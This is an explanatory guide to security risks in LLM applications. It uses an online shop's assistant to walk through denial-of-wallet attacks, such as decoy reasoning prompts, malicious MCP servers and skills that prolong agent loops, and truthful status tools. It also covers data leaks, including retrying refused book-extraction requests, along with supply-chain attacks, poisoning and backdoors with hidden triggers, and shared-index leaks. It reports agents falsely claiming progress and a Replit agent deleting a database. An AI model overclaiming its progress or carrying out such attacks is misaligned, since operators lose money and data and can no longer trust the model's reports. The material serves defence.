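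The damage per answer was also small. A 4,096-token answer cost about $0.04 at Gemini's price at the time, $10 per million output tokens, so an attacker would have to send the prompt many times. Prompts that the researchers developed for one model usually produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, although they often worked on models trained on the same DeepSeek data. The shop's system prompt and documents would also surround the attacker's text, which might weaken an attack developed on the model alone.

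An attacker can also use readable text. The OverThink attack gives a reasoning model a difficult decoy problem along with the real question. As with an indirect injection, the problem can be in a document the application retrieves. In the online shop, a product review could contain a long logic puzzle, and the shop would pay for the model to work on it whenever a customer asked about that product. The attack is easy to use but unreliable. When Miao and colleagues tested four versions, the results ranged from roughly halving the output to multiplying it by seven.

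### Output caps and other limits

Miao and colleagues tested a range of protections on a simulated service that ran the small DeepSeek model on one data-centre chip. The service received about 20 requests per minute, and 10% of them were attacks. The attacker had 20 accounts and five network addresses. The table gives the average number of requests running at once, a measure of congestion.

| Protection | Requests running |
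|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 |
| Attack without protection | 17.4 |
| Limits on requests and tokens per user | 16.4 |
| Spending cap per account, attacker rotates accounts | 15.6 |
| Address blocking, attacker uses one address | 7.4 |
| Address blocking, attacker rotates addresses | 19.3 |
| Output cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 |
| Second model that looks for excessive reasoning | 6.2 |

The limit was 20 requests a minute per user. Two attacks a minute, spread evenly over 20 accounts, come to one request per account every ten minutes. That is 1/200 of the limit, so it is not surprising that the limit made little difference. Small differences in the table may also be due to chance, since congestion was higher with rotating addresses than without any protection, and blocking some of an attacker's requests shouldn't increase it.

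The output cap worked much better because it applies to every request, whoever sends it. The second model did equally well on this measure, but it missed up to 65.6% of the attacks and judged each answer only after the service had generated it. A simpler detector that looked for repeated phrases caught fewer than 5%, because the model under attack rephrased its doubts each time.

ThinkTrap's results seem to contradict the case for output caps. Li and colleagues sent ten attack prompts a minute to their own server, which had four older consumer graphics cards. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the server slowed down almost as much as without one, and even a cap of 256 didn't keep it stable. Only a cap of 128 did, which they rightly call too short for normal use.

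The server's capacity probably explains much of this. If every answer reached the cap, ten answers of 128 tokens a minute would require 21 tokens per second, and ten of 256 would require 43. The server could apparently sustain the first rate but not the second. Ten legitimate users a minute who each needed a 256-token answer would then have overloaded it too. The experiment shows that a cap can't protect a server with too little capacity for its normal traffic, but it is weak evidence against caps on better hardware. The researchers also measured the paper's most striking figure, a fall in throughput to 1% of normal, on their own equipment, and they sent only limited trial queries to commercial services.

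Li and colleagues had more success with a scheduler that let each request generate 1,024 tokens and then moved it behind the others in the queue. This kept the service available during an attack by one user, but it slowed down legitimate requests for long answers, and several attackers together could still congest the queue. Scheduling also does little to reduce the shop's bill, because a delayed request costs as much as one that runs immediately.

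A cap can stop a reasoning model before it writes an answer. If the model uses all 2,000 tokens on reasoning, the shop pays $0.10 for the output and has nothing to send to the customer. A legitimate but complicated complaint could have the same result. The shop could measure how many tokens its normal cases use, set the cap somewhat above the longest ones, and pass any unfinished case to an employee. It shouldn't retry automatically with a higher cap, since that would give an attacker the longer answer.

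Zhang and colleagues observe that most existing remedies for overthinking aim to make models more efficient in normal use, not to withstand an attack. A model trained to reason briefly may cost less on average and still respond to a malicious prompt with 16,000 tokens. The maximum cost matters to the shop as well as the average, and of these measures only a hard cap fixes the maximum in advance.

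### Stolen credentials

The shop enforces all its limits on emails and answers in its own application. A thief who steals the application's key for the model can call the provider directly and bypass those limits. The thief might run large jobs or resell access, and the provider would charge the shop for both. One hundred of the largest GPT-6 Astra calls would cost $2,804.

The 2023 OWASP entry cites an incident at Sourcegraph, which makes tools for searching and writing code. An attacker used a leaked administrator's access token to change the rate limits on the company's interface, potentially allowing enough requests to disrupt the service. OWASP does not say how much the incident cost.

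As with the refund token, the shop should keep the model key out of the context window, and it should also keep the key out of the application's public code. The account that runs the assistant should not be able to raise its own limits. If the provider offers a spending limit, the shop should set one, because it also applies to requests made with a stolen key. None of this prevents theft, and if a thief sends a moderate number of ordinary requests, they may be hard to distinguish from the traffic of a busy day.

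### Cheaper tokens

Falling prices reduce the damage from an attack of a given size. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than for the previous version. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so the shop's ordinary call would cost about one-hundredth as much as on GPT-6 Astra. If Haiku can handle routine complaints, using it for them is a defence against denial of wallet.

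However, an attack is just as disproportionate when the price per token is lower. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, so on each of them, lengthening the output of the shop's ordinary call from 500 tokens to 15,750 would make the whole call about 15 times as expensive.

As models improve, companies also tend to give them harder work, which uses more tokens. A 25% increase in tokens cancels a 20% cut in the price per token, and the differences between tasks are far larger. In Miao and colleagues' tests, which involved no attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an average of 240 tokens on a school maths problem and 5,980 on a Terminal-Bench task. A company that moved from the first kind of task to the second would need a 96% price cut to keep its cost per task the same, and an agent that calls the model repeatedly would raise the cost further.

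Longer tasks also make protection harder, because the company has to raise its output cap to complete them. If the shop raised its cap from 2,000 tokens to 20,000 after a 20% price cut, the maximum output cost of a call would rise eightfold. Companies that run models on their own hardware benefit even less from cheaper tokens, since an attack can fill the accelerator's memory regardless of token prices.

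## Resource exhaustion in agent loops

An output cap limits the cost of one call, but an agent may make dozens of calls for a single request. Each call resends the history, so the operator pays for the same tokens repeatedly.

### The cost of rereading

Suppose a run starts with c tokens, and each turn adds a tokens of model output and tool results. The first turn reads c tokens, the second c + a, the third c + 2a, and so on. Over k turns, the number of input tokens the model reads is

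kc + a × k(k − 1)/2

With c = 4,000 and a = 1,500, a 5-turn run reads 35,000 tokens and a 40-turn run reads 1,330,000, which is 38 times as many for 8 times the turns. At GPT-6 Astra's input price, the 5-turn run costs $0.35 and the 40-turn run costs $13.30. No single call in the 40-turn run is unusually large; the last and largest reads only 62,500 tokens.

A long tool result costs more if it arrives early, because the model rereads it on every later turn. At $0.10 per read, a 10,000-token result that arrives after the first of 40 turns costs $3.90 over 39 reads, compared with $0.10 if it arrives just before the last turn.

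Zhang, Xia and colleagues observed this effect in a small test reported in *Persistent Billable State* (2026). They added 400 tokens of padding to the first result of a document search, and each of the next three calls read about 405 extra tokens, although the later results had no padding. When every result had padding, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent completed the task in every session, so its answers gave no sign of the extra tokens.

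### Caching and trimming

With prompt caching, the provider saves its intermediate results for text it has already processed and charges less for that text if the next call begins with it. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The 40-turn run contains 62,500 new tokens and 1,267,500 repeated ones, so its input cost falls from $13.30 to $1.89. The 5-turn run falls from $0.35 to about $0.13. The long run has 8 times as many turns as the short one but costs 15 times as much, so cost still grows faster than the number of turns.

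If the application trimmed the history to what the last five turns had added, the 40-turn run would read 437,500 tokens, about a third as many as with the full history, and each further turn would add the same number of tokens to the total. But trimming alters the text near the start of the prompt, which can stop the provider from reusing its cache. The agent may also need something that the application removed.

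Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling earlier results on two providers: keeping them all, replacing them with short markers, and replacing them with summaries that an ordinary program wrote. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with markers completed only 2 of 12 on each provider, while agents with summaries completed 10 and 11. On a second set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than either alternative. Summaries therefore seem clearly better than markers, at least when a program can write them. An order record has known fields, so a program can pick out the order number and status. A customer's complaint is harder to summarise, and if a model does it, an attacker's text can influence the summary.

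### Tools that prolong a run

Suppose an attacker takes over the courier's parcel-tracking server. The shop's assistant asks where a kettle is, and the server replies that the lookup is in progress and needs another call with a long argument. After several rounds, the server returns the correct delivery date, so a check of the assistant's final reply to the customer finds nothing wrong.

A cap on output per call doesn't stop this attack because each call stays under the cap. With the shop's cap of 2,000 tokens, 40 calls can generate 80,000 output tokens, which cost $4.00. The model also rereads earlier output as history on each call, which adds 1,560,000 input tokens and $15.60.

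Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built malicious MCP servers of this kind and tested them on six models and two collections of tool-use tasks. A search program repeatedly reworded the servers' messages and kept the versions that made the models write more while still finishing the task. Average output rose to between 57,255 and 90,298 tokens per query, although no single generation could exceed 16,384. The attack succeeded and the final answer was correct in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and collection. Without the attack, the models solved 84% to 100% of the tasks. Safety models that read the whole interaction flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, presumably because the text contained nothing harmful.

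The largest increase was 658-fold, from 87 output tokens to 57,255, for Mistral Large, in large part because its baseline was so small. Seed-32B produced more tokens under attack, 85,037 on one collection, but this was only 66 times its normal output. Zhou and colleagues ran all their tests in a simulator with prepared tool results, on tasks that needed only one tool. A related attack, *OTora*, lengthens an agent's reasoning up to tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

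*Clawdrain* (Dong et al., 2026) tested a similar multi-stage process in a real installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The attack came in a malicious "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that users add to extend OpenClaw. Total input rose to between 2.7 and 16.4 times that of a normal request, far below the factors in the simulator. One reason is that a real installation sends lengthy standing instructions with every call, so even a normal request used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens. The models also found shortcuts. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a script to produce the text that the skill demanded, and its input less than tripled.

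Gemini 2.5 Pro's input grew the most, from 13,337 tokens to 218,697, and its cost rose from $0.019 to $0.286. Dong and colleagues calculated the cost with all input at full price, although about 91% of Gemini's input in the attack came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much, the attack would cost about $0.06, which is still 11 times the normal request. In the most demanding setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $1.01 instead of $0.19, even though it failed to return the expected result.

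*Persistent Billable State* reports that in 243 runs across six model families, one session's total input reached 14,293 times the input of its first call. This ratio is a poor measure of harm because harmless runs also reread their history. The shop's 5-turn run, for example, would score 8.75, and would score much higher with a very short starting prompt. The dollar figures are more informative. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, and the most expensive of nine normal sessions cost $0.025, though the normal sessions had a different task.

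Zhang and colleagues also compared attacks with normal runs over exactly four turns. Two attacks raised the cost by only 19% to 31%, and a third didn't raise it noticeably. Most of the added cost in the longer sessions therefore probably came from making the agent run for more turns, which is a good reason to limit the number of turns as well as the size of each result.

### Truthful status reports

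A tool can prolong a run without withholding anything. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers software companies that charge customers a fixed subscription but pay for the agent's tokens themselves. A hostile customer adds a status tool and asks the agent not to stop until it has confirmed that some background process has finished. Other activity keeps adding updates, so the tool truthfully reports that updates remain, and the agent keeps checking.

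In one task, an agent had to create a channel and post a message. Qwen3.8-27B normally made 5 tool calls, but under attack it made 200, the limit for the test. Across five collections of business tasks and four models, the average increase was about tenfold. The largest increase in any collection was 94-fold, for Claude Sonnet 5, and in one collection no model reached twofold. Every run passed the checks for the original task. Five scanners for malicious tools flagged none of the 22 tools they examined, understandably, since each tool did what its description promised.

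The attack needs both parts and a busy system. In a test with a limit of 40 turns, Qwen never used the status tool when it had the original prompt. With the attacker's prompt and no pending updates, it checked the status once and finished after 5 calls. With the attacker's prompt and constant updates, it made 40 calls. The increase in such runs depends heavily on the limit the researchers set, since a 5-call task grows eightfold if the limit is 40 and fortyfold if it is 200. Yu and colleagues also simulated the updates and selected the tasks, so their averages don't predict what a typical company would lose.

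An honest customer could cause the same loop by asking the shop's assistant to confirm that a refund has reached their card, which can take days. The shop shouldn't pay for a model call every few seconds to check with the bank. Ordinary code can check once an hour and call the model only when the status changes.

### Loops without an attacker

Programming mistakes can also keep an agent running. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built to search an agent's source code for loops that repeatedly call models or tools without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 public projects and confirmed 68 such flaws in 47 of them.

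A quarter of the flaws were retries. In one project, the code asked the model for a plan and repeated the request until the plan was valid:

```
while not success:
    plan = model(request)
    success = is_valid(plan)
```

If the model keeps producing a plan that the program cannot read, the loop never ends. Another 24% of the flaws involved repeated tool calls. In NVIDIA's virtual assistant blueprint, the code responded to an empty answer by adding a corrective message to the history and trying again, so each retry sent a longer history and cost more than the last.

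The context window eventually stops a loop whose history keeps growing, but much too late to keep the cost down. With c = 4,000 and a = 1,500, a window of 1,050,000 tokens fills up after about 700 turns. By then the model has processed about 367 million input tokens, which would cost over $3,600 on GPT-6 Astra even without the surcharge for long inputs. The planning loop above never fills the window, because it sends the same request each time.

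Conversations between agents accounted for 21% of the flaws. Limits on individual agents offer less protection than they seem to. If a main agent can take 10 turns and call a helper in each one, and each helper can also take 10 turns, together they can use 110 turns. If each helper can call its own helpers in the same way, the total rises to 1,110. Hou and colleagues make a similar point about a reviewer that keeps sending work back to an agent. A limit on the agent's turns applies to each attempt separately and doesn't limit the number of attempts.

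Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed flaw, perhaps because many agent frameworks include a default limit. The true share is probably higher, since Hou and colleagues later found seven flaws that their program had missed. They confirmed the flaws by reading code, so the study doesn't show how often these loops run out of control in practice.

### Memory and disk space

Agents can also use up the memory or disk space of the computer they run on. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for flaws that allow this in 20 popular open-source agents. Their tool, AgentDoS, finds code that stores data and works out when the agent deletes that data. A language model then writes requests that should trigger the code, and AgentDoS revises those that use the most memory or disk space until the agent stops responding. The tool found 36 previously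 unknown flaws in 16 of the agents.

One agent limited each session to about ten messages and each download to 30 seconds, or roughly 300 MB. But it never deleted the files, and anyone could start a new session. It would take 34 downloads to fill a 10 GB disk, the size used in many of the tests, so an attacker would need only about four sessions.

AutoGPT, another of the agents, fixed a similar flaw by limiting each download to 100 MB and each working directory to 1 GB, and by deleting the directory after the task. Luo and colleagues warn that strict limits can make an agent fail at legitimate work, such as a literature review that needs many papers. Token budgets would do little against these attacks, since a request to download a huge file can be very short.

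### Limits on a run

The table compares the main controls. A tenant is a customer organisation that shares a service with others, and a circuit breaker is a rule that stops further calls when spending or errors exceed a threshold. The breaker in the table covers the whole service, but a developer can also apply one to a single session.

| Control | Stops | Misses | Legitimate work it interrupts |
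|---|---|---|---|
| Budget per task | A single run that keeps growing | Many small runs | Unusually complicated cases |
| Budget per user | One person starting many runs | An attacker with many accounts | Heavy use by honest people |
| Budget per tenant | Many accounts in one organisation | Attacks spread over several tenants | Work by colleagues of the person who used up the budget |
| Limit on steps and tool calls | Long loops, even of cheap calls | A few very large calls | Tasks that need many steps |
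| Detection of lack of progress | Repeated retries and status checks | Loops in which every step looks new | Waiting for a slow outside event |
| Timeout | Tools that hang and very long outputs | Fast or simultaneous calls | Slow tools and work at busy times |
| Circuit breaker | A sudden surge across the service | Slow losses below the threshold | Everyone's work until it resets |

The shop could check two of these limits before every call:

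```
def next_call(task, history):
    worst_case = (count_tokens(history) * INPUT_PRICE
                  + MAX_OUTPUT * OUTPUT_PRICE)
    if task.calls >= 15 or task.spent + worst_case > task.budget:
        return hand_to_employee(task)
    reply = model(history, max_output=MAX_OUTPUT)
    task.calls += 1
    task.spent += reply.cost
    return reply
```

The function rejects any call that might exceed the budget. If it checked only past spending, a task with one cent left could still make a $28 call. Helper agents should draw on the same `task`, and if they run at the same time, each must reserve its worst-case cost first so they can't all spend the same remaining money.

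Zhang and colleagues tested four limits together, on prompt size, growth between calls, tool calls and spending. They replayed 41 recorded attacks under strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the limits stopped every attack under all three. The growth limit usually acted first. Without it, the loss before the stop was 4 to 15 times higher for five of the six attack types. A replay can't show how an attacker would adapt, so the researchers also built attacks that stayed just under the growth limit. The other limits stopped those before they cost more than $0.105. The limits also stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions, and a provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two.

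The moderate growth limit interrupted only 2 of 1,050 normal runs, but the tool-call limit, which allowed five consecutive turns with tool calls, interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then made the tool-call limit depend on how much the history was growing. The new version interrupted none of the 60, and the combined limits still stopped all 41 attacks. However, the researchers had used those 60 workflows to design the rule, so it might do worse on new ones. It might also miss a long series of short status checks, since they add little to the history, and the spending limit would then have to catch them.

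A fixed spending limit can waste work that is nearly complete. In another test, 13 of 24 workflows finished with a budget of $0.10. Nine of the other 11 stopped after completing 9 of their 10 milestones. When the budget could rise to $0.13 or $0.16 after verified milestones, 22 finished. The test doesn't show whether checking milestones helped, because the second budget was also larger. If the shop only wants to avoid abandoning nearly finished cases, a slightly higher fixed budget might work just as well.

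Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, report that caps on tokens and tool calls did not reliably stop their attack. The results differ mostly because they counted an attack as successful if it wasted tokens within the cap and the answer was still correct. A cap limits the loss from each run, but the attacker can start more runs. If the shop allows $0.50 per task, 1,000 malicious emails could cost it $500. Per-user budgets help until the attacker opens more accounts, so the shop also needs a limit for the whole service.

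These protections seem to be rare in public tool code. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen MCP projects and found that 17 had at least one of the four kinds of limit, one had a limit on cost, and none had all four. But most such limits belong in the application that calls the model, as the maintainers of MCP's Python software told the researchers, so the audit provides little evidence of how well applications protect themselves.

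### Detecting lack of progress

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes several ways to detect a stalled loop. It suggests storing a fingerprint of each action and its result, and raising an alarm if the same pair recurs within a set number of steps. This misses loops in which the result keeps changing, such as when a status tool reports a different count of remaining updates each time or a malicious server numbers its stages. A similarity score can catch actions that are almost the same, but it may also stop an agent that is correctly processing 50 similar orders.

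An agent's own reports of progress are unreliable. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly revise its work on an open-ended task and measured each result with simulated users that the agent couldn't reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them did not improve the result or made it worse. A separate model that judged the changes also did poorly: 44% of the cycles it accepted had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. It made no such false acceptances on a task where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded. This was a pilot study, but it fits the rule in Zhang and colleagues' milestone test that neither the model nor a tool could approve more spending by reporting progress.

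The shop can measure progress from its own database. Finding the order, confirming that it qualifies and paying the refund each add an entry, so the application could stop a run that adds none in five turns. This rule should apply only to refund cases, because it would otherwise cut off a customer who is just asking a series of questions about kettles.

When any of these limits stops a run, the application should give the employee a list of completed actions, because the assistant may have paid the refund but not yet told the customer. The check on the remaining refundable amount prevents a second full payment, but without the list the customer might hear nothing or receive a message that the claim is still open.

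## The remaining categories: data leaks, suppliers, poisoning, wrong answers, retrieval and output

Limits on refunds and spending do little to keep the shop's customer data private or its assistant's answers correct. Six more categories cover these problems and related ones, such as tampered models and malicious tools from suppliers.

### Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02:2026)

This category covers applications that expose confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorized channel. Besides the answer to the user, HackerDNA lists tool arguments, retrieved passages, logs and the timing of replies as possible channels. Many leaks need no skill from an attacker. If the shop's document search covers a shared drive where someone has saved a payroll spreadsheet, the assistant may quote it in reply to an innocent question.

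In the best-known early result on data leaks, researchers in November 2023 used prompts full of repeated tokens to make gpt-3.5-turbo output more than 10,000 different pieces of memorized training data. This cost them about $200, or two cents per piece.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, showed that newer models could still reproduce long texts. They gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. In single runs on the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% of the text nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent random variations of the request until one worked, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

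Most of their experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less. Famous books presumably appear many times in training data, so these results are weak evidence about whether a model would leak a private letter it saw once. A company that trains a model on its customers' emails should still test for such leaks. The shop rents a general-purpose model, so its bigger risk is the data its own application puts into the context window.

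Some of that data leaves through tool arguments. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, give the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The weather service needs only the city, but the agent sends the hospital's name, which suggests to the service's operator that the user has cancer. When Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday tasks, 81% to 88% of the tool calls contained private data that the tool didn't need. Explicit privacy instructions reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o, but only to 76% for Llama-3.3-70B. These are older models, and Li and Xu chose tasks that naturally involve personal information, so the rates don't apply to tool calls in general.

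Li and Xu's remedy is a program that rewrites the arguments before the tool receives them, for example by replacing a street address with a city. On 307 calls, it cut their measure of privacy exposure by 81% to 92%, and the arguments remained good enough for every task. However, the basic version recognized only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Rewriting also cannot remove data that the tool needs, such as the delivery address the shop gives its courier.

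Agents also share too much data with each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested systems in which one agent coordinates others. Final answers leaked data in 27.2% of runs, and messages between agents leaked data in 68.8%. The paper reports that checking only final answers misses 41.7% of violations. That figure seems to be the difference between 27.2% and 68.9%, the share of runs with a leak in any measured channel. If so, it is a share of all runs, and checking only final answers would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked. The paper uses a strict standard, though, counting a message as a leak if it contains more than the task requires, even if no outsider reads it.

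Such data may reach outsiders if it ends up in logs. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026), a study of 10,655 MCP servers, explains that developers can't see what happens between tool calls, so they add detailed logs, error reports and temporary caches. Developers sometimes publish their session records too. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports finding 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data in hidden reasoning that developers had unknowingly posted online.

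The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, recommends masking sensitive fields before they reach the model and limiting the model's access to data the current user is allowed to see. Limiting access is more dependable because it doesn't require software to recognize which words are private. But it doesn't prevent leaks through logs, which need their own access rules and deletion dates.

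### Supply Chain (LLM04:2026)

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers flaws in third-party code, the usual supply chain concern, as well as third-party models and data, which an attacker could tamper with or poison. It also covers adapters, which are small files that change how a model behaves.

Some model files can run code. Pickle, a Python format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, and these instructions can call other functions on the computer. Loading a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's program before the model generates any output. Formats that store only numbers avoid this, but they don't make the model trustworthy. HackerDNA says an attacker can also hide a backdoor in the calculations described by a file in ONNX, another model format.

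SC Media reports that OWASP calls for signed files, hash checks and verified publishers, and that even five-star ratings don't show that a model is safe. A hash check confirms that a file hasn't changed, and a signature confirms who released it, but neither shows that the publisher is honest or noticed poisoned training data.

Another risk is slopsquatting. Coding assistants sometimes recommend a software package with a plausible but invented name, and an attacker can register that name and wait for someone to install the package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports a test of five leading models on 199,840 programming responses. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. This overlap helps attackers, who can find likely names without knowing which model a programmer uses.

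The models suggested an invented package in 2.2% to 3.4% of responses. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, so most attempts to install these packages would fail. At least 23 of the suggested names had previously hosted malware, and somebody registered another with malware after the test.

Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong package names produced by small local models already existed on PyPI, Python's main public registry, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. This is consistent with the 1% figure, which measures how many unregistered names somebody later claimed. A list of approved packages is safer, but someone has to review every addition, and an approved package can become malicious later.

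Third-party MCP tools carry a similar risk, and their descriptions add another, because a supplier can use them to influence the agent. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) studies an attack with a fake logging tool:

1. The user asks a question, and the agent calls the legitimate tools it needs.
2. Before replying, the agent makes one more call, to the attacker's logging tool.
3. That call can contain the user's question, the name of the last server used, the server's response and the agent's answer.
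4. The agent then replies to the user as usual.

In the shop, the logging tool would not need access to the order database, because the agent would pass along the data it had read there. Reviewing each tool's permissions separately would miss this.

A tool can also become malicious through an update. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but the next added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. If the shop had used this package, the developer would have received every reply to its customers without having to trick the model.

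The shop could have avoided this by staying on a version it had reviewed and comparing the code and descriptions before each update. But staying on one version means missing security fixes. And if the tool runs on the supplier's server, the supplier can change the code without the shop seeing the change. The shop then has to rely on limiting what its agent sends.

### Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026)

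In poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data or the model so that harmful behaviour is already present when people start using it. The attacker can do this during initial training (pretraining) or fine-tuning, or by altering documents that the application retrieves. A common goal is a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger,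 but 100 were not enough.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the largest models trained on 260 billion:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The extra clean data did not dilute the attack, possibly because large models learn more from each example. Anyone who can publish a few hundred web pages might therefore be able to poison a model if its developer collects those pages and doesn't filter them out.

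However, gibberish is easy to teach, and the largest commercial models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also found in a related experiment that further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a backdoor in agents that write computer commands, which survived the usual later stages of training. That experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share in the largest gibberish models, so it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for such an attack.

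It does show why ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. The poisoned models produced the harmful output in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. The larger poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean models.

Testing more inputs doesn't help much if the trigger is arbitrary. A trigger made of eight letters and digits has 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible values, so a test of a million of them would have about one chance in 2.8 million of including the right one. Other triggers are easy to test but hard to think of. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that makes an extra tool call to steal credentials only when the system date is in 2026, so tests with the date set to 2025 would not detect it.

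Safety training may not remove a backdoor either. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, notes that training against adversarial examples sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

Some scanners look for signs of a trigger inside the model instead of waiting for the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one from Microsoft detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That clean sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. The method works mainly on fixed triggers and may miss ones that depend on context.

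The main control is to check where training data and models come from, but nobody can read billions of documents. The shop can't inspect its provider's training data, so it also needs limits on its tools that work even if the model has a backdoor. For example, if the network blocks unapproved addresses, an extra call to an attacker's server fails regardless of what triggered it. Once someone finds a backdoor, the developer has to retrain or replace the model, which can't be done quickly.

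### Misinformation (LLM07:2026)

This category covers model output that is wrong, incomplete or unsupported but credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. Suppose the courier's record says a parcel was "delivered to depot". The shop's assistant misreads this as delivered to the customer and closes their claim for a missing kettle. An employee might notice the mistake if the assistant only drafted replies, but because it can close claims itself, the customer may be the first to notice.

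Invented packages are one example that has been measured. A programmer can look up a suggested package before installing it, but an agent may install it immediately. If 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained an invented package and the errors were independent, an agent that wrote 25 pieces of code would have a 43% to 58% chance of inventing at least one. An agent working on a single project would probably repeat the same names, so the true chance could be lower.

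People disagree about whether a failure without an attacker is a security risk. The monitoring company Coralogix calls hallucination a separate failure mode, but accepts that invented content can damage an automated system even without an attacker.

Such errors can reasonably be left to other teams. Measuring how often the assistant misreads courier records requires knowledge of the courier's terms and a good set of test cases, and a penetration tester may have neither. The category would also have almost no boundary if every wrong answer counted as a security problem.

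But an error can do the same damage with or without an attacker, and the same protection can work in both cases. Limits on database access would have prevented the deletion at Replit whether the agent had made a mistake or followed an injected instruction. Attackers can also exploit innocent mistakes, as slopsquatting shows. It therefore seems better to classify errors by their consequences than by their cause. A wrong date in a chat about kettles is a quality problem, but an assistant that can close claims or install software based on a wrong answer belongs in a security review.

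Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends basing outputs on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. The shop could have the claims software read the courier's status code directly and refuse to close a claim unless the code means "delivered to customer". This works for facts that a database records, but it is much harder to verify a judgment, such as whether a photograph shows shipping damage. A second model can check the first, but Mend.io warns that models from the same family share blind spots. Mend.io sells independent verification, so it has an interest in this argument, but the concern is sensible.

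### Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09:2026)

Many document searches compare meanings rather than words. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Weaknesses in this process can affect document retrieval, an agent's memory, and caches that reuse the answer to a similar earlier question.

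Problems arise when several customers share an index. Suppose a software company runs support assistants for 200 shops and stores all their documents together. Its search might work like this:

```
hits = index.search(question, k=5)
hits = [h for h in hits if h.tenant == session.tenant]
```

The first line finds the five closest passages from all 200 shops. The second removes those that belong to other shops. No shop sees another's text, but the number of results can still reveal something about that text.

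An employee of one shop searches for news of a price rise at a particular kettle supplier. The shop has hundreds of passages of its own, so a search of only those would always return five. If only one comes back, the other four places went to other shops' documents that matched the question better. By varying the supplier and the month, the employee may be able to work out which price rises those shops are discussing. SC Media notes that attackers may be able to infer information about other customers' documents despite authentication. According to HackerDNA, match scores and response times can also reveal such information.

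The repair is to apply the access rule before choosing the closest passages:

```
hits = index.search(question, k=5, where={"tenant": session.tenant})
```

The search can now return five of the shop's own passages, whatever the others have stored. Filtering first can make some searches slower or less accurate, and response times may still vary with the size of the whole index. A separate index for each customer gives stronger protection but costs more to run. Any shared cache needs the same rule, or a customer who asks "where is my kettle?" could receive someone else's answer.

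None of this helps if attackers can get past the login. HackerDNA reports that OWASP cites authentication flaws in Milvus, a database for embeddings (CVE-2025-64513), and RAGFlow, a retrieval system (CVE-2025-69286). Both flaws have a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

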